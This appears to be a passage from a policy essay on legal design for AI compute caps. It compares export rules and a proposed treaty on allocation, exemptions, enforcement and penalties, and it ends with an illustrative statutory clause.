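A cap on the size of a training run applies equally to everyone, whereas a cap on a country's total chips or electricity has to be divided among companies. The EU gave away at least 95% of its first carbon permits, mostly according to past emissions. Power companies then raised their prices as if they had paid for the permits and kept the difference. Free allocation under a total cap would give the leading AI companies a similar windfall, and they would lobby for larger shares each time officials revised the allocation.

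Auctioning shares of the cap avoids giving them away for free, but the richest companies can outbid everyone else, so the law would need to limit how much one owner may buy. Auctions would also give the government an incentive to sell more, since it would earn more. Congress could reduce that incentive by fixing the quantity before each auction and paying the proceeds into general funds, so that the agency gains nothing from a larger sale.

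The Diffusion Rule used neither method well. Its country allocations were free and went largely to whoever applied first. Patel and colleagues calculated that one company could use up a country's three-year allocation with a single cluster of about 13,000 GB300s, costing around $1 billion.

A draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 would have made exceptions negotiable. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, it offered fast approval for up to 1,000 GB300s and required on-site inspections for medium-sized clusters. For 200,000 or more, the buyer's government would have negotiated with Washington and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. That approach raises money and gives Washington influence, but it favors deals over the largest clusters, where a cap meant to prevent dangerous training would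 have to be strictest.

Exemptions should be few, have a stated size and expire unless someone justifies them again. Section 744.24, the November limit on rented compute, partly meets this standard because it allows no licence exceptions, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS can add some later. Like the protocol's exemption for traded goods, the exclusion for recommender systems requires a filing but has no ceiling or end date. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, either country could veto an exemption, but none would have to expire.

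### Counting, proof and penalties

A company can get round almost any limit per customer by setting up more companies to act as customers. The usual answer is to add up all the compute that belongs to one ultimate owner. Patel and colleagues give the example of Volvo, which the Diffusion Rule would have treated as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. They also expected buyers to hide ownership through shell companies, as they say Huawei has done. A law can partly address this by also adding together the compute of companies that act together, whoever owns them, and by counting all their sites.

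Concealment is less useful if officials refuse permission whenever information is missing. The November rule's presumption against chip sellers works this way. Scher and colleagues go further by requiring the owner of a declared cluster to switch it off if inspectors can't tell what it is doing. Their proposed treaty also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent.

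The rule for undeclared sites is much weaker. An inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspected country can't veto such an inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. No country has requested one, so this stronger rule is untested.

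Public reporting lets outsiders see when a limit has stopped working. The EU publishes emissions for each site, so traders quickly discovered the surplus in 2006. American export licensing is mostly confidential. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were requesting records on how officials had handled the Megaspeed case. An agency could protect trade secrets and still publish each company's total compute, its exemptions and the number of refusals.

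Published figures have more effect if someone can take the agency to court. In 2000 environmental groups persuaded a federal appeals court to reject a catch limit for summer flounder. By the fisheries agency's own estimate, the limit had at most an 18% chance of meeting its conservation target, and the court required at least 50%. An AI cap would be harder to defend this way, because American courts hear cases only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, and a general fear of AI probably wouldn't count. A company that obeyed the cap and lost business to a competitor that didn't would have a much better claim.

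Penalties need to be large enough to make breaking the cap unprofitable, even after allowing for the chance that a company isn't caught. If breaking the cap is worth $1 billion and the agency catches half of all violators, the fine must exceed $2 billion to remove the expected profit. If it catches a quarter, the fine must exceed $4 billion. In the EU carbon market, a company that hands in too few permits pays €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and must still hand in the missing permits. The equivalent for a training cap would be a fine plus deletion of the model.

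### Three sets of rules compared

The ratings below are for resistance to weakening. They don't measure whether a rule aims at the right target.

| Feature | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the number | Weak: BIS, whose department promotes exports | Partial: the Treasury and National Security Council wrote it, but BIS decides on licences | Strong: a technical body with no promotional task, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
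| Legal form | Weak: a regulation that one instruction suspended | Weak: a regulation of disputed authority | Strong: a treaty with national laws behind it |
| Automatic tightening | Weak: country limits were fixed and approved operators' limits rose | Weak: a fixed figure | Weak: no scheduled cuts, and emergency cuts lapse |
| Allocation | Weak: free, and largely first come, first served | Not applicable: no total to divide | Mostly not applicable: run limits are the same for all, but a limit on chip production would need shares |
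| Exemptions | Weak: small orders and approved operators fell outside country totals | Partial: no licence exceptions, but no ceiling for recommender systems | Partial: each needs approval, but none has to expire |
| Adding up use | Partial: it looked to the ultimate parent, but related buyers could multiply small orders | Partial: it looks to the ultimate parent, but not across unlinked sites | Partial: it adds up connected chips and forbids splitting clusters to evade it, but doesn't total small sites by owner |
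| Missing information | Partial: most sales needed a licence, but small buyers certified their own totals | Strong: a data centre's silence counts against the seller | Mixed: unverifiable chips go off, but a suspect can block an inspection |
| Public reporting | Weak: operators reported to BIS | Weak: monthly reports go to BIS | Weak: chip registers go to the technical body |
| Challenge by outsiders | Weak: little scope to sue | Weak: little scope to sue | Partial: protection and asylum for whistleblowers, but no right to sue |
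| Penalties | Partial: up to twice the value of the transaction | Partial: the same, plus loss of future chip supplies | Partial: sanctions and loss of hardware for states, with company fines left to national law |

The number of strong ratings does not reliably predict how long a cap will last, because one weak feature can be enough to end it. The Diffusion Rule ended because of its legal form, before its other faults could matter. The treaty rates best, but it is the only one of the three that no government has adopted, and negotiators would probably trade away some of its stricter terms.

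### Rigid caps and safety valves

A cap that is hard to change may be abolished sooner. A 1997 American law cut doctors' fees automatically when spending under Medicare, the public health programme for older people, grew faster than a target. Between 2003 and 2014 Congress passed 17 laws to override the cuts, and in 2015 it abolished the formula. Each postponement made the next cut larger, because the law required fees to return to their original path. Similarly, if a compute cap was meant to halve every year and Congress skipped two reductions before returning to the original schedule, the cap would have to fall by seven-eighths at once.

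Supporters of safety valves argue that controlled relief prevents this kind of collapse. The limit may turn out to be wrong, or a government may urgently need a larger model to defend against an attack. If the law makes no provision for such cases, politicians will suspend the whole cap. As a compromise, the carbon market run by a group of north-eastern American states keeps a limited reserve of extra permits, which it sells only when prices pass a set level. Once the reserve is empty, companies get no further relief that year.

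Sceptics reply that companies will focus their lobbying on the provision that allows exceptions to the cap. Foreign credits in the EU carbon market were meant to lower costs, and companies used enough of them to account for about half of the later surplus of allowances. Every large AI developer could claim that its next model was essential for medicine or defence, and the agency would have to judge that claim before it could test the model.

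The Diffusion Rule is weaker evidence for flexibility than one might expect. It already had generous exceptions for small orders and approved companies, and the administration dropped it anyway. Those exceptions did little for the governments in its second tier. As ABC News reported in May 2025, Microsoft's president told senators that the rule had made 120 countries doubt whether they could rely on American AI, and the European Commission welcomed its end. Exceptions make repeal less likely only if they help the people who can bring it about.

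Safety valves suit a cap on hardware better than a cap on training runs. A company that exceeds its chip allowance this year can accept a smaller one next year, as fishing fleets do with catch quotas, but a smaller allowance later can't undo a training run that produced a dangerous model. A small, fixed reserve therefore seems worth the risk for hardware. Any exception for training runs should be narrow enough that the limit would still be meaningful if companies used the exception every time they could.

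The EU carbon market began with a weak cap, which created the registers, audits and administration that made later reforms possible. That may be a reason to pass a weak compute cap first and strengthen it later, but the carbon market's stability reserve began 14 years after the market did. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years needs a strict cap from the start, even at a higher risk of repeal.

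### A joint project above the limit

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that governments ban advanced AI development everywhere except in one international institution. The treaty Miotti drafted with Wasil the same year has no such exemption. The argument for the exemption is that countries are more likely to accept a cap if they can share in the AI developed above it. A joint project could also work slowly and securely because it would have no rivals, and researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them.

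The main argument against exempting one institution from the cap is that the exemption is hard to justify wherever the cap is set. If the cap is low enough to exceed safely, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and it is hard to explain why only one institution may. If the cap marks the point where a model might escape human control, exceeding it is dangerous no matter who does it. A flat prohibition is also easier to defend politically than a claim that one group can be trusted with something too dangerous for everyone else.

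The dilemma arises only if the danger depends on the amount of compute and not on how carefully people use it. Care does make some technologies safer. A laboratory with good containment, for example, can safely study a virus that would be deadly in an ordinary hospital. But care may not help with very capable AI if nobody knows what containment would work. People who think careful developers could manage the risk should therefore favor the exemption, while those who think the basic science is missing should reject it.

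Even if the project were safe, it would make the cap easier to undo. It would gather the chips, staff and methods needed to go far beyond the limit, and a member government that left could take some of them home. A temporary exemption might also become permanent. After smallpox was eradicated, one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia kept the last official stocks of the virus. The World Health Organization first planned to destroy them by the end of 1993, but its members have postponed the decision ever since.

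Scher and colleagues are more cautious. They list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, alongside years of proven success in making AI safe. Establishing the cap first seems better, because a project that governments created together with the cap would have a strong incentive to argue that its next model was safe before anyone had a reliable way to check.

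### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative clause shows how several of these features could fit together in an American statute. Its figures are placeholders.

1. No person in the United States, and no company whose ultimate parent is based there, may carry out a training run above the limit anywhere in the world. No person may knowingly supply computing power for one.
2. The limit is 10^25 FLOP. It halves on 1 January each year until it reaches 10^24 FLOP. The Agency may lower it further, but only an Act of Congress may raise it or delay a reduction.
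3. A run's total includes all training of the model, and of any model whose weights it starts from, at every site and by all companies under common control or acting together.
4. Anyone who controls more than 600,000 aggregate TPP must keep records of its use. If the records do not show that a run stayed within the limit, the law presumes that it did not.
5. The Agency may exempt up to three runs a year for published reasons. An exemption expires after 12 months and may not allow more FLOP than the previous year's limit.
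6. The Agency must publish each exemption and each breach within 30 days. Anyone injured by its failure to apply this clause may sue.
7. A company that breaks the limit must delete the model and pay at least twice the run's cost or twice the model's revenue, whichever is greater.

The terms "ultimate parent" and "anywhere in the world" stop American companies from moving their training abroad to avoid the cap. They don't cover a French company that trains in France, and the United States would need a treaty for that. As in export law, the term "knowingly" makes a cloud company responsible if it is aware that a customer is very probably breaking the cap.

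The limit halves every year unless Congress acts, until it reaches 10^24 FLOP. It stops there because a lower limit would cover clusters that inspectors would struggle to find. Most estimates suggest that training methods improve faster than the limit falls. If they improve threefold a year, efficiency rises by a factor of 81 over four years while the limit falls by a factor of 10, so the largest permitted run would still have about eight times as much effective compute as at the start.

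The phrase "any model whose weights it starts from" prevents a developer from adding a lawful amount of training to someone else's large model. It is also the harshest phrase in the clause, because it would forbid even slight changes to existing models above the limit, including those that developers trained lawfully when the limit was higher. A legislature could permit small changes by adding a separate allowance, as Scher and colleagues do with 10^23 FLOP. Distillation remains a gap, because the clause doesn't count the teacher model's compute.

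The record-keeping level of 600,000 TPP is equivalent to about 38 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, these chips perform 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, just under the lowest scheduled limit. The presumption gives owners a reason to keep good records, since they could lose a model if their records are poor.

Exemptions can't begin until the second year, and none may allow more compute than the previous year's general limit. So once the limit stops falling, exemptions allow nothing extra and end without a further vote. Letting "anyone injured" sue follows the American rule on who may bring a case, which in practice favours competitors.

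The fine depends on the model's revenue because a fixed sum would soon be small for the largest companies. A model that cost $175 million to train and earned $1 billion would bring a fine of at least $2 billion. Deletion has an American precedent. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete its facial recognition models. But deletion works only if the company still holds every copy, so the ban on supplying computing power matters more. A data centre can stop a training run before there is a model to delete.
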